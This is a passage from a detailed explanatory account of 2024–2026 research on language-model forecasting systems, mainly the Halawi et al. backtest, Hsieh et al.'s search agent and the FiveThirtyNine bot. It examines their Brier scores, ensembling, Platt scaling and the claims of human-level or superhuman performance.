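The system then combines the six forecasts using what Halawi and colleagues call a trimmed mean. It halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and shares the freed weight equally among the other five. A standard trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values, but they kept all six forecasts because six are too few to throw any away.

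Suppose that on the Reddit question the base model gives 25%, 30% and 60%, and the fine-tuned model gives 20%, 20% and 15%. The median is 22.5%, and the forecast furthest from it is 60%. Each forecast starts with a weight of 1/6. The 60% drops to 1/12, and the others rise to 1/6 + 1/60 = 11/60. The final forecast is

(11/60) × (15 + 20 + 20 + 25 + 30) + (1/12) × 60 ≈ 25.2%.

A plain mean would give 28.3%, and discarding the highest and lowest forecasts would give 23.8%. The formula gives outliers less weight than a plain mean does but still counts them, which helps when an outlier reflects something missing from the other forecasts.

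The method of combining the six forecasts made little difference. On the validation questions, the individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.1676. The plain mean scored 0.1656, the geometric mean 0.1655, the median 0.1651 and the trimmed mean 0.1649. A fifth method, in which GPT-4 read all six responses and wrote a joint forecast, scored 0.1691, worse than the average single forecast.

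The gain from a plain mean equals the variance of the forecasts, as in the example of Ann, Ben and Cleo. Here the gain was 0.0020, a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, so the six forecasts were usually close together and averaging had few independent errors to cancel. This is unsurprising, since all six came from versions of GPT-4 that had read the same summaries. Members of a human crowd differ much more in what they know.

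### Choosing the settings

Halawi and colleagues chose most settings one or two at a time, by testing options on the 840 validation questions. They fixed each setting once they had chosen it. Settings they hadn't reached yet varied at random from question to question.

| Setting | Options tried | Choice | Validation Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search prompts | 6 | The two that found the most relevant articles | Not used |
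| Summary prompt | 5 | The best one | 0.193 (next best 0.201) |
| Number and order of summaries | 5 to 30, by relevance or by date | 15, by relevance | 0.177 |
| Reasoning prompt | 15 | The best three | 0.167, 0.170 and 0.174 |
| Combining method | 5 | Trimmed mean | 0.165 |

The falling scores do not measure what each step added, because later rows look better partly from having fewer randomly chosen settings. The summary prompts, for example, were tested with random reasoning prompts, many of them poor. Some choices were also close to arbitrary. The two winning search prompts found articles with average relevance ratings of 3.08 and 3.09, while the rest were below 3.04. The researchers kept both because their queries overlapped little. Twenty summaries did about as well as 15, and luck must have helped the winning reasoning prompt, which was the best of 15 on a single set of questions.

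All these trials dated the forecast halfway between a question's opening and its resolution. The researchers avoided this kind of dating in the final test because it depends on when the answer became known. Every option had the same dates, so the comparisons are reasonably fair, but the scores are less trustworthy. The crowd scored 0.160 on the same questions and dates, and the gap between the system and the crowd was only 0.005, compared with 0.03 on the test questions.

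Halawi and colleagues did not tune the relevance cut-off or the rating prompt. In replies on the LessWrong forum, they said that they had not tried extremizing, which means pushing a combined forecast towards 0 or 1, as the Good Judgment Project's algorithm did. They also did not force the forecasts to be consistent, so the model's probabilities for a question and its exact opposite generally do not add up to 100%.

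### Which parts earned the gain

Halawi and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments with reduced versions of the system, on the test questions to find out what each part contributed. The table also includes some simpler forecasters for comparison.

| Version | Brier score on the test set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Base GPT-4 and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 0.181 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 only | 0.182 |
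| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only | 0.183 |
| Base GPT-4 only | 0.186 |
| Base GPT-4 only, without news | 0.206 |
| Base GPT-4 with a simple prompt, without news | 0.208 |
| Always giving the platform's base rate of Yes answers | 0.22 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |

The full system scored 0.029 better than the simple prompt. The news accounts for 0.020 of the improvement, fine-tuning for 0.007, and better prompts and the ensemble for the remaining 0.002. GPT-4 on its own was not much better than a forecaster who knew only which website a question came from and how often that site's questions resolved Yes.

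Retrieval accounted for most of the improvement, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the prompts. A prompt that makes a model weigh arguments can do little when the model has no news to weigh. The choice of reasoning prompt seems to have mattered more with news, since the validation score fell from 0.177 to 0.167 at that stage. The 0.020 credited to retrieval therefore probably includes some help from the prompts. The researchers did not test the fine-tuned model without news, so fine-tuning might have helped more or less in that setting.

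Halawi and colleagues wrote in the forum replies that fine-tuning "helps a lot". The improvement of 0.007 is two or three times the reported standard error of each score, which suggests a real but modest effect. The researchers note that their standard errors are probably too small, because forecasts of one question on several dates are not independent. A question-by-question test of the differences would be better evidence.

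Without news, two versions of GPT-3.5 scored between 0.237 and 0.274, which is about the same as or worse than always saying 50%. With news and fine-tuning on all 13,253 examples, GPT-3.5 scored 0.183, almost the same as fine-tuned GPT-4. The weaker model was evidently able to turn 15 short summaries into a sensible probability after fine-tuning. No one tested GPT-3.5 with news but without fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the training.

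Updating the base model improved forecasts about as much as fine-tuning, which used 16 candidates and two filters. Without news, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 beat the June 2023 version by 0.011 with one prompt and 0.013 with another. Halawi and colleagues round this up to 0.02 and predict that fine-tuning the newer model would have improved the system. The similar gains were an early sign that the program around the model might matter less as models improved.

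### The released data and code

According to the conference paper's checklist, Halawi and colleagues submitted their code and data with it. They also put the raw questions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, under a licence that allows free reuse. *Raw Dataset from "Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models"* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the accompanying description, lists 50,343 questions and 6,534,042 user forecasts from 2015 to 2024, while the preprint lists 48,754 and 7,174,607. The dataset description's breakdown by question type also adds up to 48,754, so one of the totals is out of date. The repository, *forecasting_raw*, has one file per platform. Manifold's is by far the largest at 676 megabytes, and Metaculus's is 31 megabytes.

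Anyone reusing the raw files has to repeat the cleaning that reduced them to 5,516 questions. The researchers had GPT-3.5 flag entries that were not proper forecasting questions, such as "Will I finish my homework tonight?", and removed the ones it missed by hand. They also removed the Manifold and Polymarket markets with the least trading. They used multiple-choice questions only where a platform had already split them into yes/no questions. They ignored links from the comments under a question, because some commenters wrote after the answer was known.

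At least one outside programmer, getdatachimp, has rebuilt the system, in a small public code repository called *AI Superforecaster*. It works on any yes/no question, and its examples include whether Carlos Alcaraz would win the 2024 French Open. Using it on unresolved questions avoids the main weakness of the released dataset, which has become dated, as Autocast did.

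## How close the 2024 system came to the crowd

On 914 questions that opened on or after June 1, 2023, the 2024 Berkeley system had an average Brier score of 0.179. The crowd forecasts that the platforms had saved on the same dates had a better score, 0.149. Halawi and colleagues described the system as nearing the crowd and, in some settings, surpassing it. "Nearing" is fair by some measures and generous by others. The claim that it surpassed the crowd rests on a lead of 0.007 on questions where neither did much better than guessing.

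### The backtest

Polymarket supplied 300 of the test questions, Manifold 297, Metaculus 275, Good Judgment Open 38 and INFER 4. Polymarket's share rose from 2% of the training set to a third of the test set because most of the recent questions came from the two prediction markets, Polymarket and Manifold.

The five forecast dates follow the rule described earlier, which uses the closing date because the resolution date would reveal some of the answers. For a question scheduled to stay open for 70 days, about the average, the *k*-th date comes 69^(k/5) days after opening, or on about days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. The average question resolved after 42 days, so the program often dropped the last date. Across all questions, it kept 86% of the dates, or roughly 3,900 forecasts.

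Each question's score is the average over its dates, and the overall score is the average over questions. A question that resolved within a week therefore counts as much as one that stayed open for a year.

Halawi and colleagues also checked whether the models had already learned the outcomes in training. When asked about 20 major events from mid-2023, the models either said they did not know or made something up. The newer GPT-4 correctly answered all 20 questions about events before its knowledge cut-off, such as the 2022 World Cup final. The check was small, and it tested only the models' memory, not the news search.

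### The size of the gap

The system was 71.5% accurate and the crowd 77.0%. Both beat all 14 models that Halawi and colleagues tested without access to news. Those models' Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.353 for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 0.208 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Most did about as well as always forecasting 50%, or worse.

How small the 0.030 gap between the system and the crowd looks depends on the baseline. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The crowd improved on that by 0.101 and the system by 0.071, or 70% as much. The system closed about half the gap between unaided GPT-4, which scored 0.208, and the crowd (0.029 of 0.059). Measured against the platforms' base rates, which score 0.22, the system achieved 58% of the crowd's improvement. The comparison is similar for accuracy. Always answering No would have been right on 62% of the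 test questions. The system was about 10 points more accurate than that, and the crowd 15.

If the crowd's forecasts were exactly the true probabilities, a forecaster who scored 0.030 worse would typically be off by about 17 percentage points, because the expected extra penalty is the square of the error and √0.030 is about 0.17. Such a forecaster might put a 30% chance at 13% or 47%.

The gap of 0.030 is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives standard errors of about 0.003 for each score, but these are too small because they treat forecasts on the same question as independent. The standard error it gives for accuracy, 0.7 percentage points, matches the formula for independent forecasts, √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is about 4,000, the number of forecasts rather than questions. If the forecasts on each question were always right or wrong together, the true errors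 would be about twice as large, and the gap would still be five times the error of either score.

### Platforms and topics

The system trailed the crowd on every platform but one:

| Platform | Test questions | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 275 | 0.134 | 0.104 |
| Polymarket | 300 | 0.172 | 0.127 |
| Manifold | 297 | 0.219 | 0.200 |
| Good Judgment Open | 38 | 0.193 | 0.157 |
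| INFER | 4 | 0.247 | 0.310 |

The INFER result is based on only four questions, too few to draw a conclusion from. Among the three large platforms, the system came closest to the crowd on Manifold, where people bet play money and the crowd scored poorly. It was furthest behind on Polymarket, where people bet real money. The system was not trained on Polymarket questions, which may have widened that gap.

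By topic, the scores are easier to interpret next to those of GPT-4 without news:

| Topic | GPT-4 without news | System | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.177 | 0.175 | 0.171 |
| Politics and governance | 0.218 | 0.172 | 0.145 |
| Economics and business | 0.244 | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Security and defense | 0.207 | 0.174 | 0.129 |
| Arts and recreation | 0.240 | 0.221 | 0.146 |
| Science and technology | 0.178 | 0.143 | 0.114 |
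| Education and research | 0.394 | 0.163 | 0.129 |
| Healthcare and biology | 0.122 | 0.074 | 0.063 |

The system nearly matched the crowd on sports, but so did GPT-4 without any news, so this result is weak evidence of the system's skill. Many sports questions ask who will win a single game, such as one between the Charlotte Hornets and the Detroit Pistons, and on these a crowd can add little to general knowledge of the teams. Politics is a better test, and there the news-reading system closed just over half of the gap between unaided GPT-4 and the crowd. On arts and recreation, which would include box-office questions like the one on *Barbie*, it closed only a fifth of the gap.

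Halawi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these subsets, some of which are small. The standard errors for healthcare and education imply only about 30 forecasts each, from perhaps eight questions. Sports and politics together make up more than half of the test. Halawi and colleagues also write that the system falls far behind on environment and energy, but their table has no row for that topic.

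### Beating the crowd on selected forecasts

Human forecasters choose questions they know something about rather than answering every question on every date, and Halawi and colleagues argue that a system should be able to choose too. On the 840 validation questions, they found three conditions that favored the system: the crowd forecast was between 30% and 70%, the date was one of the first three, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. They then applied these conditions to the test set.

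| Forecasts included | Share of all forecasts | System | Crowd | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| First three dates | 84% as printed | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| At least five articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

(The average in the first row gives the crowd four times the system's weight. The others weight the two equally.)

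The table gives 84% as the share of forecasts made on the first three dates, which looks like a copying error. The program kept 86% of the five dates, or 4.3 per question on average, so the first three can make up at most 3/4.3 of the forecasts, about 70%. Halawi and colleagues give the share as 66% in the text of the first version, which fits that limit, and the table's 84% matches the entry directly below it. The version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS dropped the sentence with the 66% and kept the 84%.

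The system beat the crowd's Brier score in two rows, by 0.002 and 0.007. The larger lead came with all three conditions in force, where the standard errors are 0.005 for the system and 0.004 for the crowd. Halawi and colleagues call this win significant, at more than 1.5 standard errors in both Brier score and accuracy. The Brier score lead passes that threshold only with the crowd's standard error, since 0.007 is 1.4 times the system's. Researchers usually look for a lead of about two standard errors. The accuracy lead, 58.0% against 54.2%, is a little over two of the printed errors, but those errors again treat every forecast as independent, when the 22% of forecasts in this comparison came from about 390 questions. Comparing the two forecasters question by question would be a better test, and the paper does not include one. The lead could reflect a small real advantage or luck.

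The system's win also came on forecasts where neither side did much better than always saying 50%: the crowd's score was only 0.003 better, and the system's 0.010 better. The first condition largely explains these small margins, because a well-calibrated crowd that gives a probability between 30% and 70% can expect a score between 0.21 and 0.25, however skilled its members are. The condition also excludes the forecasts on which the crowd knew most.

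The same condition makes the setting an odd model of how people choose questions, because the system must see the crowd forecast to apply it, while a person who picks questions by expertise doesn't need to. The system therefore couldn't apply the condition to questions that no crowd has forecast, where an automated forecast would be most useful. When a crowd forecast does exist, averaging it with the system's forecast is a better use of it, since the average beat both the system and the crowd in every row of the table.

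The system did much better against the crowd on the validation set. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.199 and the crowd 0.246, but this lead of 0.047 shrank to 0.002 on the test set. The system also beat the crowd on early dates and on questions with many articles in validation, but lost by 0.024 and 0.033 respectively on the test set. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick conditions because they worked on one set of questions. A drop this large would also be expected if the fine-tuned model had trained on some of the validation questions, as the count of training examples suggests.

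In the abstract of their NeurIPS paper, Halawi and colleagues wrote that their system surpasses the crowd "in some settings", but in the abstract on the conference website they limited this to "a certain relaxed setting". They also wrote in the paper's checklist that the result "does not yet supersede the forecasts available on prediction markets".

### Hedging

The system and the crowd scored about the same on the half of the forecasts where the crowd was unsure, so the whole gap comes from the other half, where the crowd was below 30% or above 70%. The overall scores imply that the crowd scored about 0.05 on those forecasts and the system about 0.12. These estimates are rough because the published averages weight questions rather than forecasts, but the difference is too large for the weighting to explain.

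Halawi and colleagues attribute this to hedging. The system seldom gave very low probabilities, even when the evidence justified them. Their example is a Polymarket question on whether Kevin McCarthy, who had lost his position as Speaker, would resign from the US House of Representatives by November 30, 2023. On that day, the retrieved articles stated that McCarthy had announced nothing. The crowd's forecast had fallen to 1%, while the fine-tuned model's was 20%. The answer was No, so the model scored 0.04 and the crowd 0.0001.

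The researchers hypothesize that the model avoids extreme forecasts because of safety training, in which developers teach models to avoid overconfident statements. The McCarthy response suggests a simpler cause, a failure to reason about time. The model cited McCarthy's indecision as a reason to avoid extremes but did not consider that only hours remained. A model without safety training could make the same mistake.

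The fine-tuning filter may also have contributed to the model's hedging. The researchers kept a training example only if its forecast beat the crowd's. When the crowd said 2% and the answer was No, a forecast had to be below 2% to qualify, and a hedging model rarely goes that low, so the fine-tuned model probably saw few good examples of confident forecasts.

Hedging also fits the way the gap widens over time. As a deadline approaches, the crowd moves towards 0% or 100% and the system follows more slowly. The system was 0.024 behind the crowd on the first three dates and, judging from the overall figures, about 0.04 behind on the last two. Most of the dates come early, so evenly spaced dates would probably have made the system look worse. The early dates matter more to someone who mostly needs early warnings.

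A system that hedges can still be well calibrated, and Halawi and colleagues describe theirs as well calibrated on the test set. But the calibration errors they report, 0.42 for the system and 0.38 for the crowd, cannot be right. For binned forecasts, the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a remainder. Squaring 0.42 gives 0.176, which would leave a remainder of only 0.003 in the system's Brier score of 0.179. A remainder that small is possible only if almost every bin contains nearly all Yes or nearly all No outcomes. The crowd's figure has the same problem. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, since errors of 0.042 and 0.038 would agree with the paper's calibration plots. The NeurIPS version still has the original figures.

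### What the system added to the crowd

A forecaster who is worse than the crowd can still improve the crowd's forecast by making different mistakes. Halawi and colleagues averaged the system's forecast with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times as much weight, a ratio they had chosen using the validation questions. The average scored 0.146, against the crowd's 0.149, a gain of about one standard error.

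The size of the gain shows how much the two disagreed. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the average forecast scores

0.2 × 0.179 + 0.8 × 0.149 − 0.2 × 0.8 × D,

where *D* is the mean squared difference between the system's forecast and the crowd's. Setting this equal to 0.146 gives a *D* of about 0.056, so the two were typically some 24 percentage points apart. Had the crowd's forecasts been the true probabilities, disagreements that large would have put the system 0.056 behind. It was 0.030 behind, so the system must have been right in a fair share of the disagreements.

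Some of the gain from averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's could come from the system's caution balancing a crowd that was at times overconfident. But caution cannot explain all of it. Averaging the crowd with GPT-4 without news gave a Brier score of 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd alone, while using fine-tuned versions with news gave 0.146 or 0.147. The news and fine-tuning seem to have added a little that the crowd had missed. Halawi and colleagues also suggest giving human forecasters the system's articles and arguments, but the experiment did not test whether this would improve their forecasts.

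### FutureSearch's objection

In September 2024, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, criticized four papers on the subject in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. The critique opens by disclosing that much of the company's work would be obsolete if a simple program around a language model could forecast at a superhuman level. It calls the Berkeley paper by far the best of the four, with serious methods and a real attempt at retrieval, but objects to its wording.

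When Halawi and colleagues compared unaided models with the 50% baseline, they wrote that only the GPT-4 and Claude 2 series beat it "by a large margin", defined as more than 0.02. They then described a gap of 0.03 to the crowd as nearing human performance. FutureSearch argued that, by that standard, they might as well have written that a large margin remained between language models and human-level forecasting. It thought the title and conclusions would mislead readers, and cited comments on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, where one reader of the abstract was unsurprised that language models "can match us".

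FutureSearch also proposed calling a forecaster superhuman if it consistently outperforms the crowd forecast on a large number of randomly selected questions from a high-quality platform, and human-level if it performs on par with the crowd. The 2024 system meets neither standard. Its win on selected forecasts does not count because those questions were not a random sample.

FutureSearch's post also cites figures from Good Judgment, the forecasting company that runs Good Judgment Open. The combined forecasts of superforecasters averaged 0.146, and those of all participants on the site averaged 0.195, a gap of 0.049. The crowd's lead over the Berkeley system was three-fifths as large, which is hard to call small, although the two gaps come from different questions.

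In their defense, the authors claimed less than their readers thought. "Approaching" and the abstract's "nears" both mean that the system is still behind the crowd, and the conclusion leaves matching competitive forecasters to "the near future". The crowd is also a demanding standard. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), a blog post on the new forecasting systems, noted that the average of all entrants in the blog's own forecasting tournament ranked at the 95th percentile. Covering half the distance from GPT-4 to the crowd was a real advance in early 2024.

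"Human-level" in the title is harder to defend. Most people would take it to mean the level of an individual person, but Halawi and colleagues never compared their system with individual forecasters, though they had collected more than six million individual forecasts. Astral Codex Ten guessed that the system ranked between the 90th and 95th percentile, but nobody measured this, and a score on one set of questions can't be converted into a rank in a tournament with different questions. The post also called such systems "already superforecaster-level", which exaggerates the finding that the system came near the crowd.

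Readers of FutureSearch's post raised the opposite worry, that the crowd is too high a bar. One pointed out that the Metaculus crowd owes part of its accuracy to the extra weight on recent forecasts, so an AI system that beat it might only be better at keeping up with the news. FutureSearch replied that a few keen individuals perform at about the crowd's level, and that the comparison came from the papers themselves. It estimated that AI systems of the time could outperform average or even experienced forecasters, but that none was close to the crowd or to the top 2% on Metaculus. That is broadly consistent with the Berkeley figures. The company's commercial interest is a reason to check its arguments, and anyone can check the main one because both numbers come from the paper it criticized.

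One of FutureSearch's lesser criticisms looks mistaken. FutureSearch wrote that the system's search turned up only YouTube links and random users' tweets in an example from the paper. The paper does list such links in a sample dataset entry for the Starship question, but they come from the question's own web page, including the comments, and the system ignores links from comments. If FutureSearch meant that example, the links are not evidence of what the search finds.

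### Newer models and expert forecasters

Later models did better without any fine-tuning. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 of them on 464 yes/no questions from Metaculus, 334 from July to September 2024 and 130 from the following two months. Each model received short summaries of 30 news articles from AskNews, a news search service, and forecast every question five times. For the later 130 questions, Lu collected the news on the day each question opened to exclude later information.

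The median forecast of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 0.1352 on the first set and 0.1375 on the second. GPT-4.1 scored 0.1542 on the first set, and the older GPT-4o scored 0.1883. The small GPT-4o mini scored 0.2743, worse than always forecasting 50%. When Lu asked the models to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome, o3's score on the first set worsened to 0.1985.

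Lu concluded that the best models had surpassed the human crowd but still fell far short of experts. The data support neither claim well. Lu took the crowd score of 0.149 from Halawi and colleagues, who measured it on different questions, from five platforms and an earlier period. Lu acknowledges that scores on different question sets are not directly comparable, but still bases the conclusion on this comparison. All of Lu's questions came from Metaculus. On the Metaculus questions in the Berkeley test, the crowd scored 0.104, much better than o3's score on Lu's questions, though this comparison also crosses question sets. Lu did not score the Metaculus crowd on the study's 464 questions, so the study cannot show whether o3 beat it.

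The experts were ten forecasters with strong records, whom Metaculus paid to answer some of the same questions. Lu compares their score of 0.0225 with o3's 0.1352, but the experts' figure is a median over questions and o3's is an average, and the two can differ widely. For example, someone who says 85% on events that happen 85% of the time scores 0.0225 on most of them and 0.7225 on the rest. Their median score is 0.0225, but their average is about 0.13 because the misses raise the average and not the median.

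The like-for-like figures look very different:

| | First set (July to September 2024) | Second set (October to December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, average score | 0.1573 on 157 questions | 0.1222 on 41 questions |
| Best model, average score | 0.1352 (o3, all 334 questions) | 0.1307 (o3-pro, all 130 questions) |

On average, the experts scored worse than o3 on the first set and slightly better than o3-pro, a more expensive version of the same model, on the second. The experts answered only some of the questions, and their standard errors are 0.019 and 0.031, so neither difference means much.

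Comparing forecasters on the same questions is more reliable. Metaculus did this for the last quarter of 2024, the period of Lu's second set, with a team of ten Pro Forecasters and 44 bots. On the 122 questions both answered, the professionals did better than the best bot, with a p-value of 0.079, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The bots used models that predate o3. Lu extrapolated the trend in model scores and expected language models to reach superforecaster level on such questions before May 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a public ranking of AI forecasters, announced parity in July 2026, though Good Judgment disputes the comparison, as *The copier line* describes.

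## Two stronger claims from 2024 and the attempts to check them

Two papers from 2024 made stronger claims than Halawi and colleagues had. In August, three UC Berkeley researchers reported that their system was competitive with a human crowd and could outperform it. In September, the Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot that did about as well as the Metaculus crowd. Each group tested its system on about 200 questions or fewer, compared with 914 in the earlier Berkeley backtest, and each system's lead over the crowd was tiny.

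### An agent that searches as it reasons

The August paper, *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, was by Hsieh, Fu and Chen (2024). All three list UC Berkeley as their affiliation and credit Steinhardt's forecasting class there as an inspiration.

The 2024 Berkeley system writes its search queries before reading any news, so it cannot follow up on what it finds. Hsieh and colleagues instead used an agent, a program in which a language model chooses its own next step. Their agent follows a method called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes a thought about what information it needs, takes an action such as a Google search, and reads the result. It repeats this cycle until it gives a probability.

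The system has a high-level agent that plans the forecast and passes specific jobs to low-level agents, which have tools such as Google search and a Python interpreter for running simulations. When the researchers tried a single agent, the tools' instructions filled its context window, and it often timed out on complex questions. A low-level agent can also notice that a search request has failed and correct it. Every agent runs on GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The prompts include some forecasting principles, such as estimating the same quantity in several ways and asking why the estimates disagree. The researchers took three forecasts per question and combined them by mean or median.

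The researchers tested the system on 201 yes/no questions from Manifold that were about to resolve. They collected the questions on April 15, 2024 and recorded the market prices as the crowd forecast. The paper's main text gives the resolution window as two weeks, but an appendix gives it as April 16 to May 15. Either way, the questions resolved more than five months after GPT-4o's stated knowledge cut-off of October 2023, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answers in training. To keep out later news, the researchers limited Google searches to pages from before April 15.

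| Forecaster | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, median of three runs | 0.169 | 72.4% |
| Agent, mean of three runs | 0.170 | 73.9% |
| Manifold crowd | 0.172 | 73.8% |
| 2024 Berkeley system, rebuilt with GPT-4o | 0.177 | 68.7% |
| Agent, single run | 0.180 | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o without tools | 0.210 | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 without tools | 0.265 | 54.8% |

The agent improved on unaided GPT-4o by 0.030 with a single run and by 0.041 with the median of three. The median beat the crowd by only 0.003, and a single run did worse than the crowd. Combining forecasts gained 0.010 here, compared with 0.002 in the 2024 Berkeley system, because the three runs differed more, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. They probably differed more because each run did its own searching and could find different things, while the six forecasts in the 2024 system all used the same article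 summaries.

Hsieh and colleagues also describe the agent as more accurate than the crowd, at 73.9% against 73.8%. With 201 yes/no questions, each question counts for about half a percentage point, so two forecasters scored once on the same questions cannot differ by a tenth of a point. At least one figure must be an average over several runs or cover a different set of questions. Either way, the two were about equally accurate.

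### A weak crowd and a guessed base rate

In the same post that criticized the 2024 Berkeley system, FutureSearch made three objections to this test. One was that the human standard was low. Manifold users bet play money, and a market due to resolve within weeks may have attracted very few of them. FutureSearch also pointed to a 2023 comparison in which Metaculus clearly outperformed Manifold on the same questions. Halawi and colleagues had removed the least-traded Manifold markets from their data, but Hsieh and colleagues describe filtering only for yes/no questions about external events. The one example question they print, "Will ETH close above 3700?", is about the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and had no background note or resolution criteria.

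On timing, FutureSearch objected that the agents made their forecasts at some unspecified date after April 15, when more information was available. GPT-4o's release date supports this. The model came out on May 13, 2024, four weeks after the researchers recorded the market prices, and by then nearly all of the questions should have resolved. The test was therefore a backtest, and its fairness depends on Google's date limit, which FutureSearch considers unreliable.

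The third objection concerned the agent's reasoning on the Ethereum question, which asked about the closing price on April 30. The agent searched for historical prices but never for the current one, the most useful fact. One search result listed an Ethereum price of $3,843.49 among related tickers, with no date. The agent ignored this price, which could have been old or from after April 15. It then assumed a base rate of 30%, raised this to 35% for recent news it had not looked up, and estimated 40% from "volatility patterns". It said it had no precise modelling tools, although the system includes a Python interpreter. It averaged the three figures to get a forecast of 35%. The answer was No, so it scored 0.12.

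Without tools, GPT-4o also made up its data on this question. It assumed that Ethereum had closed above $3,700 on 50 days in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 10 in 2023, calculated a base rate of 8%, and answered 10%, which scored 0.01. FutureSearch thought it unlikely that a system relying on invented base rates could outperform even half-decent human forecasters. One trace can't show how the agent reasoned on the other 200 questions, and the average score matters more than any example. But Hsieh and colleagues chose this trace to illustrate their system, and they cite it when they admit that the agents have trouble interpreting incoherent search results.

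### FiveThirtyNine

FutureSearch was harsher about FiveThirtyNine, a much simpler system with a bolder claim. The system's announcement, *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), opens with Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, who had answered "15 or 20 [years]" when asked how long AI would take to reach superhuman forecasting. That now looks too long, judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which concerns much newer models than the 2024 bot used.

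FiveThirtyNine runs on GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The prompt tells the model that it is an "AI that is superhuman at forecasting", and the model then works through these steps:

1. Write search queries for news and opinion articles.
2. Summarize the key facts from the articles and from what it already knows.
3. Give reasons for and against the event, and weigh each by its strength and salience.
4. Combine the reasons, allowing for the tendency of news to be negative and sensational, and state a tentative probability.
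5. Check that probability, adjust it if necessary and give a final one.

FiveThirtyNine gave Donald Trump a 52% chance of winning the 2024 election. Its steps resemble the reasoning prompt in the 2024 Berkeley system, but it does not use a fine-tuned model or combine several forecasts. FutureSearch described it as two GPT-4o prompts with the most basic retrieval.

The Center for AI Safety tested the bot on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, using only articles that the search engine dated before a cutoff date. The bot was 87.7% accurate, with a stated margin of error of 1.4 points, and the crowd was 87.0% accurate, a difference of about one question. The margin of error probably reflects only how much the bot's answers varied between attempts, because the choice of 177 questions alone gives a standard error of about 2.5 points.

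Phan and colleagues reasoned that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches the crowd is superhuman too. This is partly right, since a good crowd does beat nearly all of its members. But most readers would take "superhuman" to mean better than the best people, and FutureSearch's definition requires a bot to beat the crowd consistently. Phan and colleagues defended the word by comparing their bot to image classifiers, which researchers call superhuman on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, even though doctored images can fool them. They also dropped the word in places. The announcement on the Center's website calls FiveThirtyNine "a superhuman AI forecasting bot", while the version on LessWrong, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, calls it "an AI forecasting bot". Whether the bot really matched the crowd matters more than the dispute over the word.

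### Platt scaling and a lead of 0.0018

The bot's Brier score on the 177 questions was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. Adjusting the bot's probabilities with Platt scaling then improved its score to 0.0934, better than the crowd's.

Platt scaling corrects a forecaster who is consistently too timid or too bold. It converts a probability *p* to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies this by a number *a*, adds a number *b* and converts the result back to a probability:

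p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·ln(p/(1 − p)) + b))

A value of *a* above 1 pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and a value below 1 pulls them towards 50%. The number *b* shifts every forecast towards Yes or No. Researchers choose *a* and *b* to fit the outcomes of questions that have already resolved.

With the made-up values *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by 1.5, which is the same as raising the odds to the power 1.5. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, and 4^1.5 = 8, so the new odds are 8 to 1, or 88.9%. Similarly, 20% becomes 11.1%, and 50% stays the same. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a later forecasting system, treats Platt scaling as a general form of extremizing, the adjustment that the Good Judgment Project applied to its human forecasts.

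The adjustment helps if the forecaster hedges. If the events a bot puts at 80% happen eight times in nine, changing those forecasts to 88.9% lowers the expected Brier score from 0.107 to 0.099. If they happen 80% of the time, the same change makes the score worse. Language models often hedge, so the adjustment usually helps them. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of its own analyses and other research, the adjustment improved the Brier scores of bots in Metaculus tournaments by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions.

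A forecasting system can reasonably include Platt scaling if its developers choose *a* and *b* on questions outside the test. Otherwise the adjustment uses the answers it is supposed to predict. The comparison with the crowd is harder to defend, because the developers scaled only the bot's forecasts, and this improved its score by 0.0065, more than three times its final lead. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been scaled too. It might have, because scaling doesn't improve the forecasts of a well-calibrated crowd. But a crowd's combined forecast can also be too cautious, and then scaling would have improved it as well.

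Even with the scaling, a lead of 0.0018 on 177 questions is weak evidence that the bot is better than the crowd. Suppose that on one question the bot gave a probability of 60%, the crowd gave 40%, and the event happened. The bot scores 0.16 and the crowd 0.36. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been reversed, a swing of 0.40 in the crowd's favor. The bot's total lead over the 177 questions is only 0.32, so a different outcome on one such question would have put the crowd ahead.

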